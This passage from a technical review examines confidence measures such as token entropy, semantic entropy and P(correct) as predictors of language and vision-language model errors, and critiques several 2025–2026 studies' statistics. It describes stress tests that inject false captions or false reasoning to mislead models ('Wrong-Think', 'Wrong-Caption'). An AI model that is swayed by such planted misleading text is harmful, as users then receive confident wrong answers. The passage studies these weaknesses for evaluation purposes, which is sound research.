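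By this standard, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10 to 40 percent of errors were certain, and *HACK* found 9 to 43 percent. These percentages count only errors on questions the model knew the answer to, so they are much larger than the share of all answers that were both certain and wrong. Mistral 7B knew the answers to 31.1 percent of Natural Questions. It got 9.2 percent of those wrong under the realistic introductions, and about 39.6 percent of these errors were certain by first-token probability. Multiplying the three figures suggests that it was certain and wrong on about 1.1 percent of all the questions, but this estimate is rough because the last two figures average over different sets of introductions.

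Even that figure doesn't estimate how often Mistral is confidently wrong, because it leaves out the 64 percent of Natural Questions that the model got wrong in all six attempts. Any of those answers may also have been confident. Simhi and colleagues excluded these errors to rule out the explanation that the model had learned a wrong answer.

What counts as "certain" also depends on the cut-off. In one test of Mistral 7B, the cut-off for first-token probability was 0.5, far below the 0.97 probability of the confident errors in earlier examples. Unless a measure separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, some errors will score above any reasonable cut-off, so the certain errors could be noise from an imperfect measure.

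Simhi and colleagues tested whether confident errors were just noise by checking whether they recurred on the same questions under different introductions. They divided the number of questions in both sets of confident errors by the number in either. On Natural Questions in *HACK*, with first-token probability as the measure of confidence, this overlap averaged 26 to 41 percent, depending on the model. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 5 to 14 percent. Confident errors therefore tend to recur on particular questions more than random noise would explain.

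### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy on it from five samples per prompt. Its AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the standard deviations (0.142 and 0.089) were both larger than the gap. Token entropy did worse, with an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52.

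The same measures can work well on other questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three more conventional question sets. The TruthfulQA figure depends on the set-up. Another of Cho and colleagues' tests gave 0.64 for the same model, which is still far below the results on the conventional sets.

Cho and colleagues mostly scored right and wrong answers supplied with the question set, but a user sees answers the model writes. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, scored generated answers and found a similar pattern. For three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

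TruthfulQA uses questions selected to provoke misconceptions, so such questions are much more common in it than in ordinary use. Its results show that entropy is a poor guide when a question invites a popular mistake, but not how often users ask such questions.

### Misleading context

A false statement in the prompt can make a model confidently wrong even on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to suggest a plausible wrong answer. They sampled 15 answers per question from each model with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. They counted a question as mostly correct if more than 60 percent of the answers were right, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40 percent were.

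When given the misleading passages, models were often wrong in nearly every sample. Zhou and colleagues found that on questions that went from mostly correct to mostly wrong, uncertainty became more concentrated at low values, even though the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and modest in Fanar 9B, an Arabic-centred model. Models that read images can face a similar conflict between a picture and a false caption.

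The uncertainty measure in this experiment differs from entropy in a way that matters. Zhou and colleagues compute it from logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For the K highest logits a₁ to a_K at each token, the uncertainty is:

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Suppose K is 2 and the logits are 10 and 8, so EU is 2/20, or 0.10. Adding 10 to both logits halves EU to 0.05, but the two tokens' relative probabilities stay at 0.88 and 0.12 because they depend only on the difference between the logits. EU can therefore fall without entropy falling. The comparison also averages only the lowest token uncertainties in each answer, so it measures the most confident part of the answer and may miss uncertainty elsewhere.

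Agreement between samples is easier to interpret. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the entropy of its answer distribution is low, regardless of the logits. But the model may be following its prompt correctly. When Zhou and colleagues supplied passages, they instructed the model to answer strictly from them, and an answer can be wrong about the world and still report the passage correctly. Entropy reflects how consistent the answer is given everything in the prompt, including any falsehoods.

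### Refusals and invented citations

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, point out that a refusal can have as little entropy as a confident correct answer. A model that has learned to decline certain questions may give "I don't know" a probability of 0.97. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because ten refusals all mean the same thing. If the question has an answer, P(correct) is at most 0.03, so it distinguishes the refusal from a confident correct answer.

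They give no separate measurement for refusals, but they warn that entropy will become less useful for detecting dishonesty as models learn to refuse more often. If a model refused every unanswerable question, entropy could no longer separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but there would also be no invented answers to detect. Refusals cause more trouble when a model declines a question it could have answered, because a system that accepts every low-entropy response would accept the refusal too.

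In their main experiment, Mason and Anand gave 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions to four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions asked about things like nonexistent people and fictional diseases. Token entropy had an overall AUROC of 0.757. Citations were an exception because invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce text that looks like a reference, while recalling a real one requires specific details. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

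When Mason and Anand asked the models how confident they were, the models tended to report more confidence in invented answers than in correct ones (AUROC 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance). A model can evidently have higher entropy on its invented answers and still say it is sure of them, so results based on stated confidence cannot replace results based on entropy.

### Frontier models in 2026

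The strongest models of 2026 make fewer errors, which limits how often they can be confidently wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) counts wrong answers over repeated runs of the same tests and reports that Gemini 4 Neon was wrong in 3.0 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 5.9 percent, and the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 31.2 percent. At most 3.0 percent of Gemini 4 Neon's answers on those questions can therefore be confident errors, however one defines confidence. Any share of its errors, from none to all, could be confident.

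Harder or less familiar tasks leave more room for confident errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which models matched three pieces of writing to their authors and stated their confidence. Guessing would get a third of the matches right.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
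| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |

Three of the six models performed at about the level of chance while reporting an average confidence of 73 to 88 percent. One of them, GPT-4o, got all three matches wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from random matching, so its errors were systematic. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was far less confident than its accuracy justified. The test shows that frontier models differ widely, but it used only three items and so gives little evidence of how each model would do elsewhere.

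In a larger business-reasoning test, *FirmCORe* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90.2 percent of its answers in Chinese as high-confidence, and 31.9 percent of those were wrong. About 29 percent of all its Chinese answers were therefore both confident and wrong. Two of the larger commercial Qwen models had error rates of 34.6 and 39.6 percent among their high-confidence answers. The scoring is strict, since an answer counts as correct only if all four of its fields match the reference. These three models also gave the same wrong answer in two languages for 21 to 26 percent of the questions, so agreement between languages did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

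Consistent errors in current models can also disappear quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply eligibility rules with several layers of exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected one applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right in all three. Three matching runs are only weak evidence of confidence. About six weeks later, several of the failures no longer occurred, and Opus 4.6's accuracy on that set of rules had risen from 89.7 to 98.5 percent, although the model name had not changed.

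These results rest on stated confidence or on agreement between runs. Entropy is harder to study in the strongest models because, as Mason and Anand note, their providers typically return only text, without token probabilities. Entropy can still be useful in large models when some of these probabilities are available. Mason and Anand used the five highest token probabilities from five further models, one of them with 671 billion parameters, and separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88. In the 2026 evidence, confident errors look rarer on easy questions, but it is still unclear whether they are becoming a larger share of the remaining errors, as Tan and colleagues found in smaller models.

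### Why confident errors occur

Misleading context is the best-supported explanation for confident errors, because Zhou and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed only the passage. Explanations for confident errors that occur without a misleading passage have less support. Tan and colleagues propose misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training, but leave both for future work.

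The TruthfulQA results fit the first explanation, but most self-consistent errors do not seem to be shared between models, as they should be if they came from widespread misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This may be partly because the larger model knew more of the answers. But in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared models of similar size on questions that both models knew, and the models' errors still overlapped by only 9 to 16 percent.

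*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option, with high agreement across each model's own runs (about 0.85 and 0.78 in one comparison). But both models were wrong on only 12 questions in that comparison, and the number of matching errors was not significantly above chance. Popular misconceptions probably explain some confident errors, but the low overlap suggests that many have causes specific to one model.

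The evidence on supervised training is also mixed. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20 percent of Mistral 7B's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before instruction tuning, and about 20 percent had one of at least 0.9 afterward. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning lowers entropy. But right answers can also become more certain, which raises the cut-off. In *HACK*, the share of Mistral's errors above the cut-off rose from 17.6 to 22.4 percent on TriviaQA after instruction tuning, but fell from 39.6 to 28.7 percent on Natural Questions. Instruction tuning appears to raise confidence generally, without always making errors harder to tell from right answers. The tuned models also received the questions in a different format, which may account for some of the change.

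Some confident errors are scoring mistakes. Simhi and colleagues found that exact matching sometimes rejected synonyms and minor variations, and in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* they used deliberately harsh filters to remove 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gives 900 confident right answers and 20 confident wrong ones. If the key is wrong for 2 percent of the questions, about 18 of the right answers will also count as confident errors, nearly doubling the total.

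## Which measure predicted robustness better in vision-language models?

In 14 of 15 comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, P(correct) was better than entropy at predicting whether a model would answer correctly after a change to its prompt. Its AUROC was 0.10 higher on average. They conclude that P(correct) is the better signal of "robust knowledge". But computing P(correct) requires the answer key, so it also reflects whether the model was right before the change. On questions with two options, any advantage over entropy comes entirely from this extra information.

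Apple published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it the same year.

### Five models and three changes to the prompt

All five models were made by finetuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each version writes out its reasoning before its final answer. SpaceR's training adds an explicit map of where objects are, and ViGoRL-Spatial's training ties the reasoning to coordinates in the image. Video-R1 was trained largely on video. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker were first trained on examples of reasoning produced with DeepSeek-R1, a text-based reasoning model.

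The questions test simple spatial facts, such as whether a lamp is above a table or how many chairs a picture shows. They come from the benchmarks 3DSRBench, CV-Bench, Spatial-MM and WhatsUp. About 310 of the Spatial-MM questions are open-ended, so they have no answer letters with probabilities to compare.

Each change leaves the image and the question unchanged. Stop-Think inserts an empty reasoning block, so the model must answer immediately. Wrong-Think starts the model's reasoning with a false statement, such as a claim that the image shows five chairs when it does not, and the model continues from there. Wrong-Caption puts a similar false statement before the question as a caption. For most questions, Zhao and colleagues picked the false answer at random from the wrong options.

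A control experiment shows that the content of the added text matters more than its presence. The caption "This is an image." left accuracy largely unchanged, while a correct caption raised it substantially.

Stop-Think contains nothing misleading, so robustness to it means only that the model answers correctly without reasoning. On three more benchmarks of general image understanding, Stop-Think raised accuracy in 8 of 15 model-benchmark combinations. The changes ranged from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.2.

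### How the letter probabilities are read

Zhao and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the first token it generates, keep only those of the valid answer letters, and rescale them to sum to 1. Letter entropy is the entropy of these rescaled probabilities, and P(correct) is the rescaled probability of the correct letter.

It is unclear whether this measurement comes before or after the model's reasoning. These models normally reason first, so the first token they generate is the start of their reasoning, not an answer letter. Taken literally, the definition measures which letter a model favours before it reasons.

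The results are easier to explain if letter entropy under the default prompt was measured after the reasoning, rather than at the first generated token. Entropy was higher under Stop-Think than under the default prompt in every model, which makes sense if the default reasoning had already settled on an answer. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) repeats the "first generated token" definition and gives two incompatible explanations of the increase. One is that reasoning sharpens a model's confidence. The other is that thinking before answering makes a model more cautious, even though Stop-Think removes the thinking.

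The timing affects what the experiment can show. If the probabilities were read before the model reasoned, it could favour the wrong letter at that point and still reason its way to the right answer. If they were read afterward, they partly measure agreement with the model's own reasoning, which is the problem Welch and colleagues describe.

The same document gives a separate "entropy over the answer tokens", which rose under Stop-Think for every model on all four benchmarks. These are the averages on 3DSRBench:

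| Model | Default prompt | Stop-Think |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 10.80 | 11.56 |
| Video-R1 | 0.26 | 3.05 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.000024 | 0.10 |

SpaceR's entropy values cannot have been calculated over the answer letters alone, because six equally likely letters have an entropy of only 2.6 bits. If the values are in nats per token over the whole vocabulary, they are close to the maximum of about 11.9 for Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. The answer letters would then receive at most about 15 percent of SpaceR's probability on average, and rescaling would hide this. SpaceR also produced the highest AUROC in the experiment, so it would be useful to know which token its probabilities came from.

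### Confidently misled models

Stop-Think raised entropy, meaning the models spread their probability more widely, but it left average P(correct) close to its default value, especially in SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1.

Both kinds of misleading text, Wrong-Think and Wrong-Caption, lowered average P(correct). In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, Wrong-Think brought it close to zero, while entropy changed only moderately. Since probabilities cannot be negative, an average near zero means that P(correct) was low on nearly every question. Zhao and colleagues describe these models as "confidently misled".

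Average entropy was higher with the misleading text than under the default prompt. But a researcher cannot tell from this increase whether a model has become unsure of the right answer or has moved most of its probability to a wrong one.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" and told the models to choose it when unsure. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models chose it for 0.6 to 8.1 percent of questions under the default prompt and 0.7 to 8.4 percent under Wrong-Think. SpaceR chose it less often under Wrong-Think (3.4 percent) than under the default prompt (6.3 percent). These low rates support the view that the models were misled rather than merely uncertain, although models may also be poor at using such an option.

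Zhao and colleagues tested corrective cues by adding a disclaimer such as "But I could be wrong." to the false caption, or a similar "but" clause to the false reasoning. Average P(correct) recovered substantially, often to nearly its default level, while entropy stayed above its default level. They infer that the models still "know" the right answer and can return to it.

Another possible explanation is that a disclaimer simply makes a model less likely to choose whichever answer the text names. On a yes-or-no question, a model that avoids a false "yes" gives the correct "no" without using the image. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this, because disclaimers also lowered accuracy when the added caption or reasoning was correct. In one of their examples, ViGoRL-Spatial had to choose whether books or shelves were closer to the camera. With a disclaimer, it changed its answer from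 the shelves to the books, which was correct, but its reasoning still described the shelves as closer. Recovery would be better evidence of retained knowledge if it occurred on questions with several options, where a model that avoids one wrong answer can still choose another.

### Entropy fell during training

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to see how entropy changes during reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer in the required format, or 0.1 for the format alone. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the eight. The questions covered spatial relations and counting, and two of the three training mixtures also included 2,100 geometry problems.

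In every mixture, the average letter entropy of correct answers fell steadily during training. It fell under the default prompt and all three changes, even though the training data contained no Stop-Think examples. One mixture added correct or false captions and reasoning to 40 percent of the spatial and counting questions. This made the model much more robust to false captions, and entropy fell further under the default and Wrong-Caption prompts.

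The models trained without those additions also became more peaked, but false captions still reduced their accuracy sharply, so a fall in entropy during training is not evidence that a model has become robust. Accuracy improved during training under every kind of misleading text, so falling entropy and rising accuracy often coincide. The entropy figures cover only correct answers and so can't show whether wrong answers became more peaked too. Zhao and colleagues also warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes by more than they varied between training mixtures.

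### The AUROC comparison

Zhao and colleagues computed both measures under the default prompt, then checked which questions each model answered correctly after each change. They used negative entropy, so a higher score means a more peaked distribution. The positive cases for the AUROC are the questions the model answered correctly after the change.

| Model | Stop-Think: entropy | Stop-Think: P(correct) | Wrong-Think: entropy | Wrong-Think: P(correct) | Wrong-Caption: entropy | Wrong-Caption: P(correct) |
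|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.732 | 0.958 | 0.778 | 0.945 | 0.638 | 0.722 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.653 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.594 | 0.635 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.727 | 0.899 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.670 |
| Video-R1 | 0.740 | 0.881 | 0.814 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.732 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.565 | 0.818 | 0.657 | 0.637 | 0.487 | 0.653 |
| Mean | 0.683 | 0.857 | 0.721 | 0.776 | 0.604 | 0.682 |

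P(correct) predicted robustness better than entropy in every case except Vision-R1 under Wrong-Think. Its mean advantage was about 0.17 for Stop-Think, the only change without misleading text, compared with 0.06 for Wrong-Think and 0.08 for Wrong-Caption.

The paper describes the advantage as significant but reports no confidence intervals for it. Some differences are very small, such as 0.006 for VLAA-Thinker under Wrong-Think. For comparison, an AUROC of 0.61 calculated from 1,000 later-right and 1,000 later-wrong questions has a standard error of about 0.013. The 15 comparisons are also not independent, because the models share a base model and each model's three results use the same default scores.

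Zhao and colleagues attribute "high robustness calibration" to SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1. They call these three "stubborn experts" because the models tend to keep an answer when given false reasoning. They attribute "brittle confidence" to VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, which more often follow the false reasoning to a wrong answer.

The paper exaggerates the contrast by citing different measures for SpaceR and Vision-R1. The values above 0.94 cited for SpaceR are its P(correct) scores under Stop-Think and Wrong-Think, but the 0.565 cited for Vision-R1, which the paper calls close to chance, is its entropy score under Stop-Think. Vision-R1's P(correct) score there is 0.818, so using P(correct) for both models reduces the Stop-Think gap from 0.393 to 0.140. The grouping mostly holds, since all three models in the first group score higher than both in the second in five of the six columns.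 The exception is entropy under Wrong-Caption, where VLAA-Thinker slightly exceeds ViGoRL-Spatial.

A high AUROC also shows only that later errors are predictable, and they may still be common. If every correct answer with a default probability below 0.99 later became wrong and the rest stayed correct, the AUROC could be 1 even if most of the answers became wrong.

The two groups change order on a different task. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to draw a box around a described object and measured how much the box overlapped with the correct one. A false caption reduced SpaceR's overlap by 39 percent and Video-R1's by 52 percent, compared with 6 percent for VLAA-Thinker and 13 percent for Vision-R1. False reasoning reduced SpaceR's overlap by 80 percent and Vision-R1's by 11 percent. SpaceR's high AUROC on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the model resists misleading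 text in general.

### How much comes from the answer key?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, and all its distributions are equally peaked. The top answer always has a probability of 0.97, so P(correct) is 0.97 when the model is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. After a change to the prompt, 63 of the 70 right answers are still right, and 3 of the 30 wrong ones have become right. There are now 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which make 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs:

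| Question that is right after the change | Question that is wrong after the change | Pairs | Ranking by P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | Wrong before | 1,701 | Correct |
| Right before | Right before | 441 | Tie |
| Wrong before | Wrong before | 81 | Tie |
| Wrong before | Right before | 21 | Incorrect |

Counting each tie as half, P(correct) has an AUROC of (1,701 + 261) / 2,244, or 0.87. Entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 because it is the same for every question. Neither measure predicts which 7 of the 70 right answers will fail. P(correct) scores higher only because it separates the answers that were right at the start from those that were wrong.

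Only the 441 pairs in which both answers began right, about a fifth of the total, test whether a score can identify which right answers survive. If the right answers had slightly different probabilities, P(correct) could rank every one that survived below every one that failed. The overall AUROC would still be 0.78, even though this is the worst possible result on those pairs. With the opposite ranking, it would be 0.97.

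P(correct) may still contain information about stability in the real models, but neither a high AUROC over all questions nor a large advantage over entropy is enough to show that it does.

With two options, the only information P(correct) adds to entropy is whether the model's first choice is right, which comes from the answer key. If P(correct) is above 1/2, the first choice is right, and entropy falls as P(correct) rises. Below 1/2, the first choice is wrong, and entropy rises with P(correct). We can therefore reproduce the ranking by P(correct) by placing all the questions the model got right above those it got wrong, then ordering the first group from low to high entropy and the second from high to low. Because the ranking is the same, so is the AUROC.

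For example, a model answering four two-option questions might give two right answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 and two wrong ones with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90. P(correct) is then 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, and ranking the answers by correctness and entropy together gives the same order. Several of the paper's example questions have only two options, including the one about the lamp and those about which of two objects is closer.

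With more options, entropy and a label don't fully determine P(correct), but the difference shrinks as the distributions become more peaked. Vision-R1 is an extreme case, since the scale of the published chart implies that its average letter entropy is below 0.06 under every prompt. A question whose right answer has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 must have an entropy of at least 0.47 bits (0.33 nats), so at most about a fifth of the questions can be in that range, whichever unit the chart uses. On the rest, P(correct) is close to 1 or 0 and mainly shows whether the model was right.

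The pattern in the AUROC table also fits this explanation. A label for initial correctness predicts later correctness well when few answers change, but poorly when misleading text changes most of them. In the example above, the label's AUROC is 0.87. If only 35 of the 70 right answers stayed right, and 3 wrong ones still became right, it would be 0.68. If only 7 stayed right and 1 wrong answer became right, it would be 0.60.

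Similarly, P(correct) did best under Stop-Think. It did worst under Wrong-Think in VLAA-Thinker (0.611) and Vision-R1 (0.637), the two models whose average P(correct) fell nearly to zero under that change. These invented survival rates cannot show how much of the measured advantage came from the answer key. The table would look the same if P(correct) measured real knowledge that misleading text often overrides. The two explanations make different predictions only for questions the model first answered correctly.

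### Which questions were included?

Zhao and colleagues say their test separates questions on which a model "remains correct" from those on which it "succumbs to the attack". This wording suggests that they kept only questions the model answered correctly before the attack, but neither the description of the test nor the *Supplementary Material* mentions such a filter.

The scores suggest that the test was not limited to questions the model initially answered correctly. When the model's first choice is correct, P(correct) equals the top probability. On two-option questions, the top probability and entropy give the same ranking and therefore the same AUROC. On questions with more options they can differ, but rarely by much when the distributions are very peaked. SpaceR's scores of 0.958 and 0.732 under Stop-Think would be surprisingly far apart if the test had included only initially correct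 answers.

A filter could still be compatible with such a gap if the probabilities came from before the reasoning. The model could then favour another letter at first but still end on the right answer, so P(correct) would not equal the top probability. In that case, P(correct) would show how strongly the model leaned towards the right answer before reasoning, but calculating it would still require the answer key.

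Including initially wrong answers creates a further problem for the misleading prompts. When a model gets a two-option question wrong, the false caption must name the answer the model already chose. The model is then unlikely to change its answer, so the question almost automatically counts as not robust. With four options, the randomly chosen false answer matches the model's error a third of the time, if the choice is independent of that error. P(correct) is already low on these questions, so it gets credit for predicting errors that the caption did not cause.

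Differences between benchmarks can also inflate an AUROC. In the training experiments, accuracy under Stop-Think was about 97 percent on WhatsUp and 55 percent on 3DSRBench. If 1,000 questions from each were combined, a score that gave all WhatsUp questions one value and all 3DSRBench questions a lower one would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, without distinguishing any two questions within a benchmark. Pooling may affect entropy too, especially where benchmarks differ in their number of options, because more options allow higher entropy.

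### P(correct) as a diagnostic

P(correct) requires an answer key, which is a drawback only when it is compared with entropy as a measure of confidence. Researchers who test a model on labelled questions already have the key, and they can use P(correct) to learn things that neither entropy nor accuracy shows.

P(correct) can reveal weakening support for the right answer before the answer changes. If a false caption lowers P(correct) from 0.95 to 0.55 on a two-option question, the model still answers correctly and its accuracy is unchanged, but a slightly more persuasive caption might have changed the answer. Entropy would also rise in this case. But if P(correct) fell further to 0.05, entropy would return to its original value even though the model had switched to the wrong answer. This is why Zhao and colleagues needed P(correct) to identify the confidently misled models.

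P(correct) can also separate two kinds of wrong answer. A model that gives the right option 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55 is much closer to being right than a model that gives the right option 0.01. A researcher comparing stages of training could use the average P(correct) to see whether errors were moving towards the right answer, even if accuracy had not yet changed. The researcher should also report the individual values, because an average of 0.50 could come from values of 0.50 on every question or from values near 1 on half the questions and near 0 on the rest.

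There is less reason to use P(correct) as a predictor when the change to the prompt is known, because someone with the model, the questions and the answer key can make the change and count the errors directly. Prediction is useful when a change takes a lot of work to test or is not yet known. The score then has to predict errors under changes other than those used to validate it.

In ordinary use, the right answer is unknown, so users cannot set a threshold on P(correct). Zhao and colleagues write that robust models allow users to filter out errors with a confidence threshold. The relevant evidence for such a filter is the AUROC of entropy, which is 0.487 to 0.710 for false captions, rather than the higher values for P(correct). The top probability could also serve as a filter without knowledge of the right answer, but the table does not include it.

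### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would use only questions that a model answers correctly under the default prompt and check which answers stay correct when the prompt changes. P(correct) would then equal the top probability, as long as the researcher measured the probabilities of the answer letters at the point where the model gives its answer. The test would compare measures of how concentrated the probabilities are, without giving any of them an advantage from the answer key. If the top probability predicted which answers stay correct clearly better than entropy did, that would be evidence for the part of Zhao and colleagues' claim that does not depend on initial errors.

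Such a test needs questions with at least three options, because with only two, the top probability and entropy always rank answers identically. Researchers should also compute the AUROC separately for each benchmark and number of options, so that easy benchmarks do not inflate it. They should use token probabilities rather than agreement between samples, because answers that agree in every sample, like those in Xu and colleagues' study, all get the same score.

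The test could include a score designed for misleading text, which divides the probability of the right answer by that of the wrong answer the text names. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, with the right answer first in both. If a caption names the second option and doubles its odds against the right answer, the model's answer becomes wrong on the first question (0.40 × 2 is more than 0.60) but stays right on the second (0.15 × 2 is less than 0.55). Entropy and top probability would both wrongly rank the first question as more robust, because it has lower entropy and a higher top probability.

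Some answers change with any change to the prompt. Repeating the test with the neutral caption "This is an image." would show how many answers are this unstable. If a score predicted failures equally well under neutral and false captions, it would measure general instability more than resistance to misleading text.

Questions the model first got wrong deserve a separate analysis of whether it later switches to the right answer. P(correct) may have an advantage here, because the model seems more likely to switch to a right answer it gave a probability of 0.40 than one it gave 0.01, and entropy does not show which option is right. For false captions, the researcher would also have to record whether the caption gave the model's original wrong answer.

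If researchers want one AUROC over all the questions, they should use the answer key with entropy too, by ranking initially right answers above initially wrong ones and then ordering each group by entropy, as in the two-option example. Any remaining advantage for P(correct) would then have to come from how the model divides its probability among three or more options. They should also report the AUROC of the right-or-wrong label alone, which is already 0.87 in the 100-question example.

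Confidence intervals should be calculated for the difference between two scores on the same questions. Resampling whole images, each with all its questions, would account for the fact that errors on questions about the same image tend to occur together. The models should also come from more than one family. Zhao and colleagues found that misleading text reduced the accuracy of two models based on InternVL3-8B, but their AUROC table covers only the five models built on Qwen2.5-VL.

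## What do confidence measures show in other models that read images?

When a picture and a text disagree, entropy can help predict which one a vision-language model will follow, but not which is right. *When Modalities Conflict*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports this pattern in six models and is the study most favourable to entropy in models that read images. Other studies tested entropy and related scores as detectors of wrong answers or poor inputs, in a wider range of models than Zhao and colleagues used. Their results depend heavily on answer length, whether the model reasons first, and how often it refuses to answer. None of them computed P(correct).

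### Entropy and the choice between image and text

In each main test, Zhang and colleagues combined an image of coloured shapes, a text that gives one shape a different colour, and a question about that shape's colour. They varied the difficulty of the image and the text separately, using 400 groups of 14 images and three texts. The easiest image has one large shape on a white background. The hardest has a small target among 70 other shapes, most of which overlap it. The easiest text states the colour directly ("The triangle is blue"). A harder one says that the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The hardest relies on general knowledge, such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

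They then asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and computed the entropy of the answer token each time. Entropy rose with difficulty. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B, it went from about 0.25 on the easiest images to more than 1.5 on the hardest. To compare the two sources, they used:

relative entropy = 2 (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

(In information theory, "relative entropy" usually refers instead to a distance between two distributions.) The value used here lies between −2 and 2, and it is negative when the model is more certain with only the text. If H_text is 0.2 and H_image is 0.6, the relative entropy is −1. It is also −1 if the entropies are 0.02 and 0.06, because only their ratio matters.

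Zhang and colleagues kept the cases in which a model had read each source correctly on its own, then showed it both sources together. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as relative entropy rose, whether total entropy was low or high.

The models differed in their balance point, the relative entropy at which they followed each source half the time. A balance point of −0.5, for example, means the model usually follows the text only when the text's entropy is below 60 percent of the image's. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they favoured the image, while the LLaVA models were near zero or favoured the text. The balance point moved considerably when Zhang and colleagues used other sets of questions, so it must depend partly on the questions, although they interpret it as a stable preference of the model.

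The answer LLaVA-1.6-7B favoured also changed between layers of the network. Near the balance point, it switched between the image's answer and the text's answer 1.43 times on average, compared with 0.71 times in clearer cases.

None of this shows whether the picture or the sentence is right. When the picture is accurate, a simple false sentence has low entropy and draws the model towards a wrong answer. The entropies and the predicted choice would be the same if the picture were out of date and the sentence accurate, but following the sentence would then be correct.

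The result is relevant to robustness because, if we treat the image as the truth, relative entropy predicts whether a model will keep a right answer when given a false statement, without needing an answer key. However, calculating it requires the entropy of both the image and the false statement, so one must already know the misleading text. Zhang and colleagues also report curves but no AUROC, and a curve can fall steadily on average even if the measure predicts individual cases poorly.

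### Answer length changes which score works best

Seifi and colleagues compared scores on a more common task, detecting whether an answer is wrong. They tested twelve InternVL and Qwen-VL models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. None of the scores needs extra training or an answer key. These are the average AUROCs by length of answer:

| Score | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
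|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy (temperature 1) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy (10 samples) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Kernel language entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy, but it measures how similar the answers are instead of grouping them by meaning. It had the best average AUROC but needed eleven runs of the model per question. Token entropy did nearly as well on short answers with two runs. P(True) did best on single sentences. It is the model's judgement of whether an answer is correct, which can be wrong, so it is not the same as P(correct). Stated confidence did badly because the models gave the maximum value for about 81 percent of the answers that had a readable score.

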